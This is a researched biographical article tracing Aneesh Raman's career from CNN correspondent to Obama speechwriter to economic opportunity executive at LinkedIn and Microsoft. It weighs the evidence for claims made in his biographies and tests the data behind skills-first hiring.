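# Aneesh Raman: his career from CNN and the Obama White House to LinkedIn and Microsoft

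## How did Raman become a CNN correspondent in the Middle East?

Aneesh Raman is an American executive who drew wide attention in May 2025, when he argued in *The New York Times* that artificial intelligence is breaking the "bottom rung" of the career ladder, the entry-level jobs in which new workers do simple tasks and learn the skills for later posts. He began his career in television, working for CNN from 2002 to 2008, and then joined Barack Obama's presidential campaign. After the election he wrote speeches for the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, and took a communications post at the Pentagon. Louis Chan, who profiled him for the news site AsAmNews in 2016, says he joined President Obama's speechwriting team in 2011. By 2016 he was a vice president at Raise.me, a start-up that tried to widen access to college, and by late 2017 he was at Facebook, where he served as head of economic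 impact. In March 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced Raman's appointment as an adviser. He went from there to LinkedIn, the professional networking site that Microsoft owns, and in 2024 became its first chief economic opportunity officer. In September 2026 he reportedly took the same title at Microsoft.

### Children's television and Harvard

As a Harvard student, Raman went by Aneesh V. Venkataraman. Monica Ramirez profiled him under that name in *Sophomore Hosts Emmy-Winning Show*, published in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, on 30 September 1998. The home town (Wellesley, Massachusetts), class year (2001) and television programme in the profile all match Raman's later biographies.

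Raman started reporting by chance in seventh grade, when a local cable-access station came to his school's science fair but its reporter never showed up. He offered to do the interviews, and the station asked him back to learn editing. In 1992 he began reporting for a children's radio news programme at WBZ, a Boston station. Three years later he joined a children's sports show, *Kid Company's Sports World*, where he often filled in for the host.

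That host left in the summer of 1998 and Venkataraman got the job. Jody Snider, the executive producer, told Ramirez that his "professionalism and confidence" had put him ahead of many professional sportscasters. The programme, now renamed *Kids Talk Sports*, aired live on Sunday evenings on New England Cable News, which reached more than 2.3 million homes. It was for children between 9 and 15 and took calls from viewers. Venkataraman presented, wrote scripts and did some of the producing. He probably never planned a career in sport, though. He was studying government, had worked for Boston's NBC affiliate during the previous school year and interned at CBS News in Washington over the summer, and told Ramirez that he was interested in political journalism.

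Later biographies credit him with an Emmy for the show. According to *Wellesley High School Author*, a short note on him from the Wellesley Free Library in his home town, he won a local Emmy in college for "his weekly show". This doesn't fit the dates well. Ramirez put the award in 1997, for an interview with the football quarterback Drew Bledsoe, but Raman became host only in the summer of 1998. He also finished high school in 1997, so he would have been in college only if the award came late that year or the ceremony was held the next year. He had reported for the programme since 1995, however, and may well have shared in the award as one of the team. A second Emmy, won after he became host, would explain the discrepancy, but the library gives no year or category and nothing else points to one. The evidence supports only that the programme won an Emmy while he was one of its reporters.

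He took his degree in government in 2001, according to the careers podcast Time4Coffee. According to the library, he graduated magna cum laude and held a Fulbright, the US government's scholarship for study, research or teaching abroad, but the library doesn't give the country or subject. Judging only from the dates, he could have spent a year abroad between graduating and starting at CNN in the autumn of 2002.

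### Bangkok and the tsunami

His first job at CNN was as a freelance assignment editor on the International Desk, he recalled in his resignation note, which the trade magazine Adweek printed in 2008. Assignment editors help decide which stories a newsroom covers and which crews it sends. Raman first appeared on screen in 2004, reporting on young people and that year's presidential election. By the end of the year he was a video correspondent in Bangkok.

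He was there on 26 December 2004, when an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami in the Indian Ocean. In CNN's *Interviews With Tsunami Survivors* (2004), broadcast the following evening in the United States, he told Larry King that buildings had swayed in Bangkok, some 500 miles north of the island of Phuket. In the first hours he worked by telephone, reaching tourists on Phuket who did not speak the language and knew only to go uphill. By the time he spoke to King, he was on the island, reporting by video phone. He said the water had pulled back out to sea with such force that it dragged away children and old people who could not hold on, and that the death toll had more than doubled in a day because bodies had begun to wash ashore.

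A taped report from the same day, in CNN's *South Asian Tsunami Kills 22,000* (2004), gives a better idea of how he worked. It opens with pictures that an Australian tourist shot from a rooftop as a wave hit Patong Beach. It then follows Julia Lebeau, a 26-year-old Belgian survivor who had watched the sea drain away and wondered, like everyone else on the beach, where the water had gone. When it came back, she jumped from a collapsing building to another, sat out a second and a third wave, saw bodies floating, and ran. Raman found her in a hospital among hundreds of survivors from at least 20 countries. She hoped to be home for New Year. Raman ended the report with local residents, many of whom had relatives missing and no home left.

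Twelve years later he told Chan that at first it had been impossible to convey the scale of the disaster, so he and his colleagues told the stories of individual survivors. He also believed that the coverage had helped bring in millions of dollars in donations, which is plausible, though it is hard to trace donations to any one network. On New Year's Day 2005 he was still in Phuket, reporting that travellers had cancelled 70 percent of hotel reservations and that the tourism minister wanted the island running again within a month to help the people who lived off tourism (CNN, 2005).

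Some accounts say Raman was the first Western reporter to go live from Phuket. When CNN moved him to his next post, it called him only "one of the first journalists" to report live from there within hours of the tsunami, according to *CNN International announces anchor appointments*, a notice on an Indian television trade site. Raman described his team to Chan in much the same words.

The coverage won a duPont Award, a major American prize for broadcast journalism. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anderson H. Cooper* also lists the award among the honours of the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper, so it belonged to the network's team. The Wellesley Free Library describes Raman as "winning awards for his war coverage" without naming any, but the one award that can be tied to his CNN years is for covering a natural disaster.

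### Baghdad and a new title in Cairo

CNN announced his transfer to Baghdad as international correspondent, and he spent about a year there in 2005 and 2006. He travelled with American forces, followed the National Assembly's debate over a new constitution, and covered the trial of the deposed president, Saddam Hussein. Chan calls him CNN's main Baghdad-based reporter in that period, though Arwa Damon and Michael Ware also reported on the war for the network. Cooper once told Ware on air that Ware had covered it more closely than just about anybody Cooper knew.

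For much of 2006 Raman had no fixed base. He reported from Iran, Syria and Lebanon, and on 19 September he reported from outside the United Nations in New York ahead of a speech by Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. In December CNN made him Middle East correspondent, based in Cairo.

This is where the phrase "CNN's first Middle East correspondent" comes from, which the Wellesley Free Library and others repeat. It is true only in the sense that Raman was the first to hold a region-wide post under that title, since CNN already had journalists in the region. Jane Arraf opened a CNN bureau in Baghdad in the late 1990s, according to Delmarva Public Media's *Jane Arraf*. The announcement of Raman's appointment, which ran in Al Bawaba's *Cnn international announces changes in Newsgathering operations* (2006), also mentions a Jerusalem bureau with a chief, Kevin Flower, and a correspondent, Ben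 Wedeman. John Vause had reported from Jerusalem since October 2003. Tony Maddox, a CNN news executive, explained in a staff memo that Adweek published that "this new title" reflected Raman's reporting from across the Middle East, while the others each covered a city or a country.

### The night of Saddam Hussein's execution

Within weeks of the Cairo appointment, Raman was back in Baghdad for the broadcast his biographies mention most, his coverage of Saddam's execution. An Iraqi court had sentenced Saddam to death for the killing of 148 men and boys from the village of Dujail after an attempt on his life in 1982. On 29 December 2006, American time, an Iraqi appeals judge told CNN (2006) that the hanging would happen before dawn in Baghdad, or by 10 p.m. in New York. Raman was on air at 3 a.m. Baghdad time and still there three hours later when Cooper's programme began.

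The transcript of that hour, CNN's *Death of a Dictator* (2006), shows that Raman had no access to the execution and relied on what colleagues could pick up from Iraqi and Arab television. While he waited, he reported what officials had told him, including that Saddam would receive a red card signed by the justice minister before he died. Saddam's own regime had given such cards to the people it was about to execute. Cooper then asked where the execution would take place. Before answering, Raman reported that Al-Hurra, an American-backed Arabic-language channel, was saying it had happened ten minutes earlier. He immediately added that only Al-Hurra had the news. A moment later, he said Al-Arabiya, a pan-Arab network, was reporting it too. Cooper repeated several times that CNN had not been able to confirm either report.

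Whether he was first therefore depends on which other outlets are counted. Adweek tracked the cable channels that night, and its companion post, *CNN quotes Arabic news as saying Saddam has been executed*, tracked the broadcast networks. *How and What to Show of Saddam Hussein’s Hanging*, an article on the film critic Emanuel Levy's site, gives nearly the same order.

| American network | Time (Eastern) | Basis of its first report |
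|---|---|---|
| CNN | 10:06 p.m. | Al-Hurra |
| Fox News | 10:08 p.m. | Al-Arabiya |
| MSNBC | 10:09 p.m. | Al-Arabiya |
| NBC | 10:14 p.m. | Arabic-language stations |
| CBS | 10:18 or 10:19 p.m. | Its own confirmation |
| ABC | 10:25 p.m. | A senior US official |

Raman reported the execution two minutes before his nearest American rival, citing Al-Hurra. According to the companion post, the Arab news services "had the story first". The Wellesley Free Library describes him as the first television reporter to break the story, which is wrong because Al-Hurra is a television channel. When he resigned in 2008, Adweek called him the first Western journalist to announce the execution, "quoting Arab television". That is closer, but the logs leave out the BBC and other European broadcasters, so the record shows only that he was first on American television.

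An ABC employee argued at the time that waiting had been the better journalism, because ABC went on air with official confirmation. The next hour of CNN's coverage gives this argument some support. In CNN's *Saddam Hussein Executed* (2006), Raman wore a flak jacket because he expected celebratory gunfire as the news spread. By then CNN had reached a witness, who described people dancing around the bodies and chanting Shia slogans. Raman also told viewers, as part of "what we know", that Saddam's half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti and the judge Awad al-Bandar had been hanged with him, though earlier that evening he had qualified the claim with "if we believe these reports". Iraq actually hanged the two men on 15 January 2007. Iraqi state media had made the mistake first, and Cooper repeated it too.

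Raman's questions that night are more useful in hindsight than the bulletins. He wondered whether the execution could still change anything in Iraq, or whether the sectarian violence in the streets was already sustaining itself.

### Explaining Iraq to Americans

After Baghdad, Raman spent much of his time covering Iran, which he visited about a dozen times. He reported on the dispute over its nuclear programme and, as he later told Chan, on Iranians who wanted greater freedom and better relations with the West.

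*Aneesh Raman Talks About Reporting From Iraq* (2007), a post on the independent fan blog All Things CNN, brings together two occasions in 2007 when Raman discussed his work. On 5 July he told more than 150 people at the Clinton School of Public Service in Little Rock, Arkansas, that reporters in Iraq had become targets: "There's money on our heads". They travelled with their own guards and could seldom spend more than an hour in one place before word of their location got out. It is hard to see how anyone could get to know a neighbourhood under those conditions. On the night of the execution, CNN got much of its information from watching other channels.

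The other difficulty was that the audience at home had stopped listening. Car bombings and kidnappings had become what Raman called the "white noise" of Iraq. He thought most Americans had already made up their minds about the war and that further reporting did little to change them. This was discouraging for someone who would later tell Adweek that all his jobs came down to explaining complex things simply.

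He did not sound discouraged in the other interview, which he gave to the South Asian Journalists Association soon after the Cairo appointment. He had been living out of two suitcases for six months and was glad to have a place of his own. He called his interest in news an "addiction" that had survived the hardships of the job, and told young South Asian journalists who wanted to go abroad to pursue every opportunity and not give up.

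About a year and a half later he quit. In his 2008 note to colleagues, which Adweek reproduced in full, he thanked CNN for fulfilling "the dreams of a kid who grew up watching the news". He wrote that he was leaving journalism as well as the network and had not yet worked out what to do next. Within weeks he was at Obama's campaign headquarters in Chicago.

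## How did he move from speechwriting to work on economic opportunity?

Raman arrived in Chicago without a job. He told Chan that in May 2008 he packed up in Cairo, left CNN and turned up at Obama's headquarters, and that "a lot of people thought I was crazy". Other biographical notes date his departure to June. Both dates may be right if he left Egypt in May and stayed on CNN's payroll for a few more weeks. Chan writes that Raman had been overseas for four years and that journalism no longer satisfied him.

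The campaign took him on as an intern. He was about 28 and had been covering a whole region for an international network, so this was a big step down. He soon moved up to advance work overseas, travelling ahead of a candidate to arrange venues, transport and places for the press. Chan doesn't mention which trip this was for, but it was most likely Obama's foreign tour that July.

Next he wrote speeches for Joe Biden, then a senator, whom Obama chose as his running mate in August. P2008's *Key People-Sen. Barack Obama (D-IL)*, a directory of the campaign's staff, lists Jeff Nussbaum as Biden's travelling speechwriter and doesn't include Raman in the vice-presidential team. His absence is only weak evidence that he didn't write for Biden, because the directory covers mainly senior people and names only about a dozen of some 70 full-time advance staff. He was probably a junior writer among the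 communications staff who supported Biden. He told Chan that he had been part of a historic campaign "even in a small way".

### Speeches for Geithner and Obama

After the election Raman went to the Treasury as speechwriter to Timothy Geithner. The department was spending public money to keep banks from failing, including some that voters blamed for the financial crisis, and it was asking Congress to rewrite the rules of finance. Geithner's speeches had to explain all this to people outside the industry. Raman was still in the job in July 2010, when a Treasury photographer photographed him and Geithner going over a speech. None of Raman's biographies connects him with a particular speech of Geithner's, so it is hard to tell how much of the public case for the rescue was his.

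He then became associate director of the Pentagon's Office of Communication, Planning and Integration, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 3.5.19* (2019), which has the fullest list of his posts. Chan calls the work strategic communications, which means making sure that what a department tells the public matches what it is doing. Raman could have worked there for at most a year and a half, since he joined the president's speechwriters in 2011.

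In December 2012, Obama was about to visit a manufacturing plant in Redford, Michigan, and Raman recalled in *Can Silicon Valley Save The American Dream?* (2016) that his draft of the speech needed an ending. Obama often closed with a person whose life stood for something larger, so Raman made a few calls and found Willie Carter, who was about to complete 60 years at the plant. Carter had been late for work once, in 1977, and had been away once, to serve in the Korean War.

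Policy staff, lawyers and senior aides then usually comment on the draft, and the president changes what he likes. One of Obama's speechwriters recalls in Literary Hub's *What Was It Like to Be Edited by Barack Obama?* that speeches on civil rights were an exception, because the two of them could work on these alone. Obama also spent a lot of time on speeches that another president might have left to the writer. VTDigger (2022) quotes Cody Keenan, who later ran the speechwriting office, on how nervous he was to write for a man who had called himself the better speechwriter.

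The published text carries only the president's name and shows none of these changes. When former speechwriters claim a speech as theirs, they usually mean they wrote the first draft and saw it through the revisions.

### "Most of us used to be them"

Raman told Chan that his favourite of the speeches he worked on was about immigration, and that his second favourite was one Obama gave to a big gathering of Asian Americans. Chan doesn't give a date or place for the immigration speech, but Raman described its ending. Obama warned that debates about immigration often descend into "us" versus "them", reminded his audience that most of "us" used to be "them", and went through one immigrant group after another. All of this is in the official text, *Remarks at Del Sol High School in Las Vegas, Nevada* (Obama, 2013), so Raman almost certainly meant the speech of 29 January 2013, which opened the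 president's second-term push for immigration reform.

Most of the speech is about policy. Obama wanted tougher enforcement, a path to citizenship for 11 million undocumented immigrants, and changes to legal immigration that would let foreign students stay and start companies. To become citizens, the undocumented immigrants would have to pass a background check, pay taxes and a penalty, learn English and go to the back of the line. Obama then predicted that the debate would become more emotional as Congress got closer to a deal, and the passage Raman remembered begins there.

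The passage relies on the pronouns "us" and "them". At first "them" means the undocumented immigrants of 2013. Once Obama has said that "most of us used to be them", it also includes his listeners' grandparents. He makes an exception for Native Americans and gets a laugh by mentioning Ken Salazar, his interior secretary, a Mexican American whose family had lived in the same place for 400 years. He then lists immigrant groups, briefly saying why the Irish, the Germans and the Scandinavians came, before simply naming the Polish, the Russians, the Italians, the Chinese, the Japanese and the West Indians. He pairs Ellis Island with Angel Island, the immigration station in San Francisco Bay, which presents European and Asian arrivals as equals. By the time he closes the list with "before they were us, they were them", anyone who has recognised their own family in it has already half accepted the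 newcomers.

Obama aimed the ending at the feeling that immigrants are a different kind of people, and family history is a good argument against that. Pointing to a great-grandmother who came through Ellis Island doesn't answer the many opponents of reform who minded illegal entry more than immigration itself. Obama had addressed their objection earlier in the speech, when he conceded that the undocumented "broke the rules" and set out what they would have to do to make up for it.

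Like the Redford speech, this one ends with the story of one person, Alan Aleman. His parents had brought him from Mexico when he was a child, and he was among the first people in Nevada to receive temporary permission to stay. He was in his second year of college, wanted to become a doctor and hoped to join the Air Force. Raman had similarly told the story of the tsunami through individual survivors.

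The evidence that Raman wrote the speech is mainly his own account in *West Wingers*, a collection of essays by 18 former Obama officials published in September 2018. The publisher, Penguin Random House, lists his chapter as "Before We Were Us", which nearly quotes the Las Vegas speech. The book's editor, Gautam Raghavan, told The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, that Raman reflects in the chapter on writing the president's major speech on immigration reform and traces his own family's journey from India. In a later interview, Raghavan (2020) added that the chapter is about Raman's father, his love of John F. Kennedy and his immigration to America. Raman's father was therefore one of the people the speech called "them", which helps explain why Raman was proudest of this speech. Raghavan worked in the White House at the same time and would probably have known if Raman's claim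 were false. There is no good reason to doubt it, as long as "writing" allows for Obama's own changes.

The Wellesley Free Library also calls Raman the first Indian-American speechwriter to a president. This may be true, but the library offers no evidence. Chan, writing for Asian American readers, doesn't make the claim, and The American Bazaar introduces Raman only as an Indian American and former Obama speechwriter. Both had good reason to mention that he was the first if they knew it.

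### A job "reviving the American Dream"

Five months after the Las Vegas speech, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill with a path to citizenship, as Obama recalled in an address that ENEWSPF (2014) published. The House of Representatives never voted on the bill, so it did not become law. Raman left the administration in 2013. According to Chan, stagnation in Congress led him to look outside politics, and he came to see technology companies as another way to get things done.

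His first job in the industry was at OZY, a daily news and culture site. Adweek reported that OZY hired him as a senior editor for public relations and marketing. The governor's office lists him as its vice president of growth from 2014 to 2015, so he probably changed posts or titles while he was there. He had moved from Washington to San Francisco for a job in new media, but soon afterwards decided to look for one that had "reviving the American Dream" in its description.

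The search took two months, and he described it in the essay that tells Willie Carter's story, which *Fortune* published on 12 January 2016, the day of Obama's last State of the Union address. To Raman, Carter embodied the American Dream because a factory job had brought him into the middle class and given his children and grandchildren a base from which to go further. Raman thought this was becoming rare. The middle class was no longer a majority of Americans, and poor children's opportunities increasingly depended on the income they were born into. He feared that income would become "like a genetic trait", passed on largely unchanged. Economists call the problem economic mobility. At LinkedIn he would speak of economic opportunity, by which he means access to education, jobs and advancement that match a person's ability.

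Raman wrote that government does a great deal of good but is inefficient and slow to innovate, and that non-profits struggle to attract talent, take risks and expand what works because they are always chasing funds. He therefore wanted private companies in Silicon Valley to build products that make money and help poorer Americans at the same time, instead of getting rich first and turning to philanthropy later. He named several start-ups that he thought were trying, including LearnUp, which helped unemployed people find jobs and learn new skills, and Stride Health, which helped people sign up for health care.

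He acknowledged that this was unusual. When he told people in San Francisco that he wanted "social impact", they either sent him to a non-profit or advised him to forget about it and join a profitable firm that was "disrupting dinner". He called the founders and investors he admired "outliers", and admitted that few companies with a social purpose had a real chance of making much money. This is the weak point of the essay, because Raman describes what the founders hoped to do but has no results to report, and if few such companies can make money, it is unclear why more investors should back them. His answer to the question in the title was "Yep – if it wants to", but that leaves the motivation unexplained.

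Raman chose Raise.me, a company led by chief executive Preston Silverman. It let high-school students earn small scholarships from colleges for good grades and other achievements, beginning well before they applied. The idea was that teenagers who could see the money adding up would be more likely to think they could afford college. Raman was vice president of growth until 2017. He told Chan he had thought that widening access to higher education was the best way to expand opportunity.

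### Facebook's travelling classroom

In 2017 he moved from a start-up to Facebook. The governor's office gives his title there as head of economic and social impact policy, which he later shortened to head of economic impact. The best-documented part of his time there is Community Boost, a tour of American cities that offered free training in digital skills.

Mark Zuckerberg announced it in St. Louis on 9 November 2017. Levy (2017), in *Facebook Community Boost*, promised something for four groups of people:

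| Who | What Facebook offered to teach |
|---|---|
| Job seekers | Digital and social media skills |
| Would-be entrepreneurs | Turning an idea into a business, setting up a free presence on Facebook |
| Business owners | Finding new customers nearby and abroad |
| People new to the internet | Digital literacy and online safety |

The tour began in St. Louis in late March 2018. Facebook (2018) scheduled Houston and Albuquerque for April, then Greenville, South Carolina, and Des Moines, Iowa. It originally planned to visit 30 cities that year. By June the target was 50, according to *Facebook Community Boost Announces 9 New US Cities* (Frisbie, 2018), which repeated a pledge to train a million business owners and workers by 2020.

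The training differed by city. In Albuquerque, Facebook worked with a community college to offer certificates in digital marketing and 32 scholarships for coding courses of 10 or 12 weeks (Facebook, 2018). It also trained local instructors, who could go on teaching after the tour left. In Seattle, according to *Facebook Community Boost*, a notice from the Washington State agency OMWBE, help desk staff gave one-to-one advice on Facebook Pages, Instagram and Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to buy Facebook advertising. A coding course can lead to a new occupation, whereas advice on Ads Manager may well help a shop but also teaches its owner to buy advertising from Facebook.

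Facebook had a lot to gain from this. Ortutay (2017), in *Zuckerberg nears end of US tour, wants to boost small biz*, reported that more than 70 million small businesses used Facebook but only 6 million of them advertised. If one in a hundred of the others started to, the company would gain about 640,000 advertisers, though most of these businesses were outside the United States, beyond the tour's reach. Zuckerberg told her that he probably wouldn't be the one announcing the programme if it were "purely about our ad business", but that it would be "good for our products and business". Facebook also needed political support. A week earlier, its top lawyer had testified in Congress about Russia's use of the platform to meddle in the 2016 election. Levy's announcement included supportive statements from four governors and two mayors.

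The company's case for the training was weaker than it looked. Levy cited a survey in which 62 percent of small businesses said that digital or social media skills were an important factor in hiring, more important than where a candidate had gone to school. But the respondents were all businesses that used Facebook, and Facebook had helped to commission the survey. In *Wrapping Up Community Boost 2018 in Miami*, written at the last stop of the year, Sandberg (2018) counted 50 cities, 20 community colleges and 100 partner organisations. She wrote that Facebook was "getting closer" to the million, but did not say how many people it had trained or how many had found work.

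Raman's part in Community Boost is uncertain. The Wellesley Free Library credits him with "launching the global Community Boost program", but Zuckerberg announced it and Dan Levy, the vice president for small business, signed the launch post. AZ Big Media describes Raman as a member of Facebook's global policy team and reports his explanation that in Phoenix the company would train small businesses and, over the following months, begin partnerships to teach unemployed and underemployed workers. That suggests he worked on the jobs side of the programme and spoke for it in public. He may have done much more behind the scenes, but "launching" overstates his role.

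### Sacramento and the pandemic

On 5 March 2019, Governor Newsom announced Raman's appointment as senior adviser on strategy and external affairs at the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, which works to attract companies and jobs to California. The job paid $165,000 and did not require the state senate's approval. Three years earlier, Raman had described government as slow and inefficient. He had since spent about two years at the kind of company he had hoped would do better, and he doesn't seem to have publicly explained why he returned to government.

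Raman had a broad role in an office with a broad remit. His biography for the SXSW festival, whose participants supply their own descriptions, calls him a senior economic adviser who was "helping to shape and communicate" the state's economic agenda and its response to the pandemic. This fits the post that Newsom gave him, since external affairs largely involves dealing with businesses, local officials and the public. It is also much the same job that he had done for Geithner during the previous economic crisis. The biography doesn't support the stronger claim that he led California's economic response, which is also less believable. An adviser can have a great deal of influence on such a response, especially if he is good at explaining it, but the governor and his department heads made the decisions.

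## What were his jobs at LinkedIn, and what is he doing at Microsoft?

Raman moved from the governor's office to LinkedIn between 2020 and late 2022. He can't have left Sacramento before the spring of 2020, because he worked on the state's response to the pandemic. By 13 December 2022, when his essay *The job market of the future is all about skills* (Raman, 2022) appeared, he was a LinkedIn vice president and head of its Opportunity Project. *Aneesh Raman*, an entry on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, also lists him as LinkedIn's head of thought leadership, a marketing term for articles and talks that establish a company as an authority on its subject. The entry gives no dates, but this title appears to be the earlier one, so he had probably joined LinkedIn at least some months before the essay.

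He was still a vice president when he appeared at the SXSW festival in 2024. The best estimate is that he became chief economic opportunity officer that autumn, though LinkedIn doesn't seem to have announced the appointment at the time. In a 2025 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *AI will break the career ladder; that’s good news*, he recalled that "our CEO just made up this job" eight or nine months earlier. The interviewer asked about his *New York Times* essay of 19 May 2025, so the appointment can't have been before late August 2024, and the podcast's biography lists him in the post "since 2024", so it was no later than December. Raman is the only source for how the job came about.

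The chief executive was Ryan Roslansky, who had run LinkedIn since 2020. Raman said the job was built around his skills and the company's need, and that the same was "going to happen for all of us". His case is an odd one to generalise from, because a chief executive can create a post for a vice president whose work he already knows, while someone applying for a first job usually has to fit a vacancy.

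### The Opportunity Project

The project's published descriptions mention no courses or job placements, although its name suggests a training scheme like Facebook's. MIT Sloan Management Review, which hosted a webinar with Raman, said the project's purpose was to work with leaders in business and government to build a "more transparent, dynamic, and equitable global labor market". Raman told Masters of Scale that workers in the existing market don't know whether they are underqualified or underpaid, and their bosses don't know either, so employers reduce their risk by choosing people with a well-known university or company on their CV.

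Most of his documented work is persuasion. Raman wrote articles for employers, gave interviews and appeared on podcasts such as PwC's *Is talent hiding in plain sight?*, whose presenter called him "a powerful advocate for skills-based hiring". The webinar promised three ideas for a talent strategy and ten measurements to track it. He may also have advised companies and governments privately, which would leave little public record.

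His promotion doesn't seem to have changed the work much. *Aneesh Raman*, a short biography from Masters of Scale, describes the chief economic opportunity officer as working with leaders around the world to create economic opportunity for every member of the global workforce. The Opportunity Project had been built around the same aim, which is LinkedIn's corporate vision. Raman did say, however, that once he realised AI could write, he began to consider which first drafts he could leave to it, and that over two years he spent more of his time talking with people.

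### The case for skills-first hiring

Until about 2024 his main cause was skills-first hiring, which means choosing workers by what they can do rather than by their degrees, past job titles or former employers. He made the case for it with Cat Ward, a vice president at the non-profit Jobs for the Future, in Fortune's *The next era of work will be about skills–not pedigree* (2023). More than 70 percent of American jobs required a degree, they wrote, but less than half of the workforce had a bachelor's. Seventy-six percent of Black workers and 83 percent of Latino workers had no four-year degree. Employers who complained of a lack of talent were therefore turning away most workers before looking at their abilities.

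An invented example shows how the change would work. A company hiring a junior data analyst receives 100 applications, 40 of them from graduates. If it requires a degree, it rejects the other 60 unread. Suppose it instead gives everyone the same one-hour test, in which they clean up a spreadsheet of sales records, find out which region is losing customers and explain the answer in a paragraph. Eighteen graduates and 12 people without degrees pass. The degree requirement would have excluded those 12 and kept 22 graduates who couldn't do the task. The company now has 30 good candidates instead of 18, but it has had to design a fair test and mark 100 answers.

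Some employers had begun to take the first of these steps. The World Economic Forum's *5 ways a ‘skills-first’ approach unlocks access to future jobs* (2023) lists Accenture, Apple, General Motors, Google and IBM among the companies that removed degree requirements for several roles in 2022. But Elyse Rosenblum, who runs the consulting firm Grads of Life, told Raman for his December 2022 essay that removing the requirements was "just the first step", and that employers also needed tools to assess people fairly.

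Data analysis is a favourable example because it is easy to test. Joseph Fuller, a management professor at Harvard Business School, told Constantz in *LinkedIn bets on skills over degrees as future labour market's currency*, a Bloomberg article from June 2023, that few licences prove a skill to an employer outside fields such as construction. Communication and teamwork are especially difficult to verify, which is one reason companies rely on degrees as a rough sign of them. Fuller thought structured interviews and psychological assessments had helped, but that companies still had limited capacity to use them. This matters for Raman's later argument because the human skills he expects AI to make more valuable are mostly hard to test.

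Raman told Constantz that policymakers, academics and non-profits had been discussing skills for decades without employers, but that employers had now joined the discussion and were asking, "How do I do this?" Constantz attributed their interest to the very tight job market of the previous two years, which had forced companies to search more widely for workers. If so, they might lose interest once workers were easier to find. Raman and Rosenblum took up this problem in *Focus on Skills to Grow Your Workforce*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, when many businesses were expecting a recession. They asked how employers could keep investing in skills and get a return on the money.

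### What LinkedIn counted

Raman's figures came largely from LinkedIn's own platform. The company calls its map of the labour market the Economic Graph. According to People Matters' *Why skills are the new currency*, in 2025 it covered 68 million companies, 15 million jobs and 1.1 billion members, and listed 41,000 "normalised" skills. Normalising means treating different names for the same skill as one, so that a profile listing "customer relations" can match a vacancy asking for "client management". This helps with another of Fuller's worries, that employers and applicants have no shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show that a member has the skill.

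By April 2026 LinkedIn claimed more than 1.3 billion members and 70 million companies, according to The American Bazaar. Few other organisations can track so many job openings and careers, but LinkedIn's data covers only the people and employers who use it.

These are the main figures that Raman and LinkedIn used to show that skills-first hiring was spreading:

| Published | Figure | What LinkedIn counted |
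|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | About 1 in 5 US jobs did not require a four-year degree, up 25 percent in a year | Job postings on LinkedIn |
| January 2023 | 24 percent of US postings did not require a degree, up from 15 percent in 2020 | Job postings on LinkedIn |
| December 2022 | More than 40 percent of hirers used skills data to fill posts | Employers hiring through LinkedIn |
| June 2023 | More than 45 percent of recruiters searched by skills data | Recruiters using LinkedIn |
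| December 2022 | Posts about skills-first hiring roughly doubled in a year | Posts in members' feeds |

The first two figures are hard to reconcile. A job that requires no degree at all also requires no four-year degree, so the January share should be no higher than the December one. Most likely, they cover different months or one of them is loosely worded. Both show an increase, but neither article explains how LinkedIn treated postings that didn't mention education.

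A bigger problem is that the phrase "no longer require", which Raman used in December and again, with Ward, in January, implies that employers dropped the degree requirement for particular jobs. But the share would also rise if LinkedIn attracted more vacancies for shop and warehouse jobs that had never required a degree. The figures on recruiters raise a similar doubt, since a recruiter can search for people who know accounting software and still interview only the graduates among them.

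Job postings also show only what employers say they require. Raman and Ward acknowledged this in Fortune, citing a survey in which 80 percent of employers believed in putting skills before degrees, but 52 percent were still hiring from degree programmes because it felt less risky. Constantz cited the same survey and concluded that there had been little large-scale progress. The LinkedIn figures are reasonable evidence that employers were opening more vacancies to people without degrees, but the argument depends on how many of those people were hired, which the figures don't show.

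LinkedIn also stood to gain from the change in hiring that Raman was promoting, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. In February 2023 it launched a feature that compares a member's skills with those a job calls for, and it was developing hiring tools based on the same data. Employers that stop filtering applicants by degree need another way to sort them, which would increase demand for these products.

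### Raman and the chief economist

Skills-first hiring was company policy as well as Raman's own cause. Three weeks before Raman's December essay, *LinkedIn's CEO says skills are replacing a college degree* (Thier, 2022) quoted Roslansky's hope for "a much more efficient, equitable labor market". Raman's essay and his article with Ward both end with the prospect of a labour market that is "more efficient and equitable than ever before". Whoever wrote the line first, Raman was again putting an institution's case into words, as he had for Geithner and Obama.

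The head of LinkedIn's research was Karin Kimbrough, its chief economist, not Raman. She testified to a committee of the House of Representatives on 22 June 2023 about moving to a skills-based economy. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Karin Kimbrough* (2023), she said that she led a team of economists and data scientists and had spent more than 20 years in macroeconomic research and finance. Microsoft had her on its WorkLab podcast to explain trends in work, and introduced her as the person with the "big-picture view" from LinkedIn's research.

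The two titles are easy to confuse, particularly when a headline calls Raman a "LinkedIn executive" and the article quotes LinkedIn data. Kimbrough's job was to study the labour market, while Raman's was to use the company's data to persuade employers and governments to respond to what was happening there. His degree is in government, and none of his biographies mentions training in economics. He could still be well informed, since he worked alongside people who studied the subject full-time, but the reliability of any figure he quotes depends on LinkedIn's analysis.

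### The move to Microsoft

On 3 September 2026, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Tech Moves*, a column on the technology site GeekWire, that Microsoft had named Raman chief economic opportunity officer. Raman thus kept his title when he moved from LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary, to the parent company. Two months later, in *The rules of getting ahead are changing in the AI era*, Stoller (2026) described him as holding the post.

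Meanwhile, the leadership above Raman had changed. Roslansky took charge of Microsoft's Office products in June 2025 while still running LinkedIn, according to Day (2025), in *Microsoft’s LinkedIn chief to run office group in AI shakeup*. He and Raman published a book on careers and AI in 2026. In April of that year, Roslansky stepped down as LinkedIn's chief executive but continued to oversee the company from Microsoft. His successor, Dan Shapero, had been LinkedIn's chief operating officer and now reported to him. Shapero also used the phrase in Raman's title, saying that "LinkedIn is about economic opportunity", according to AdTech Today's *LinkedIn Appoints Dan Shapero as Chief Executive Officer*.

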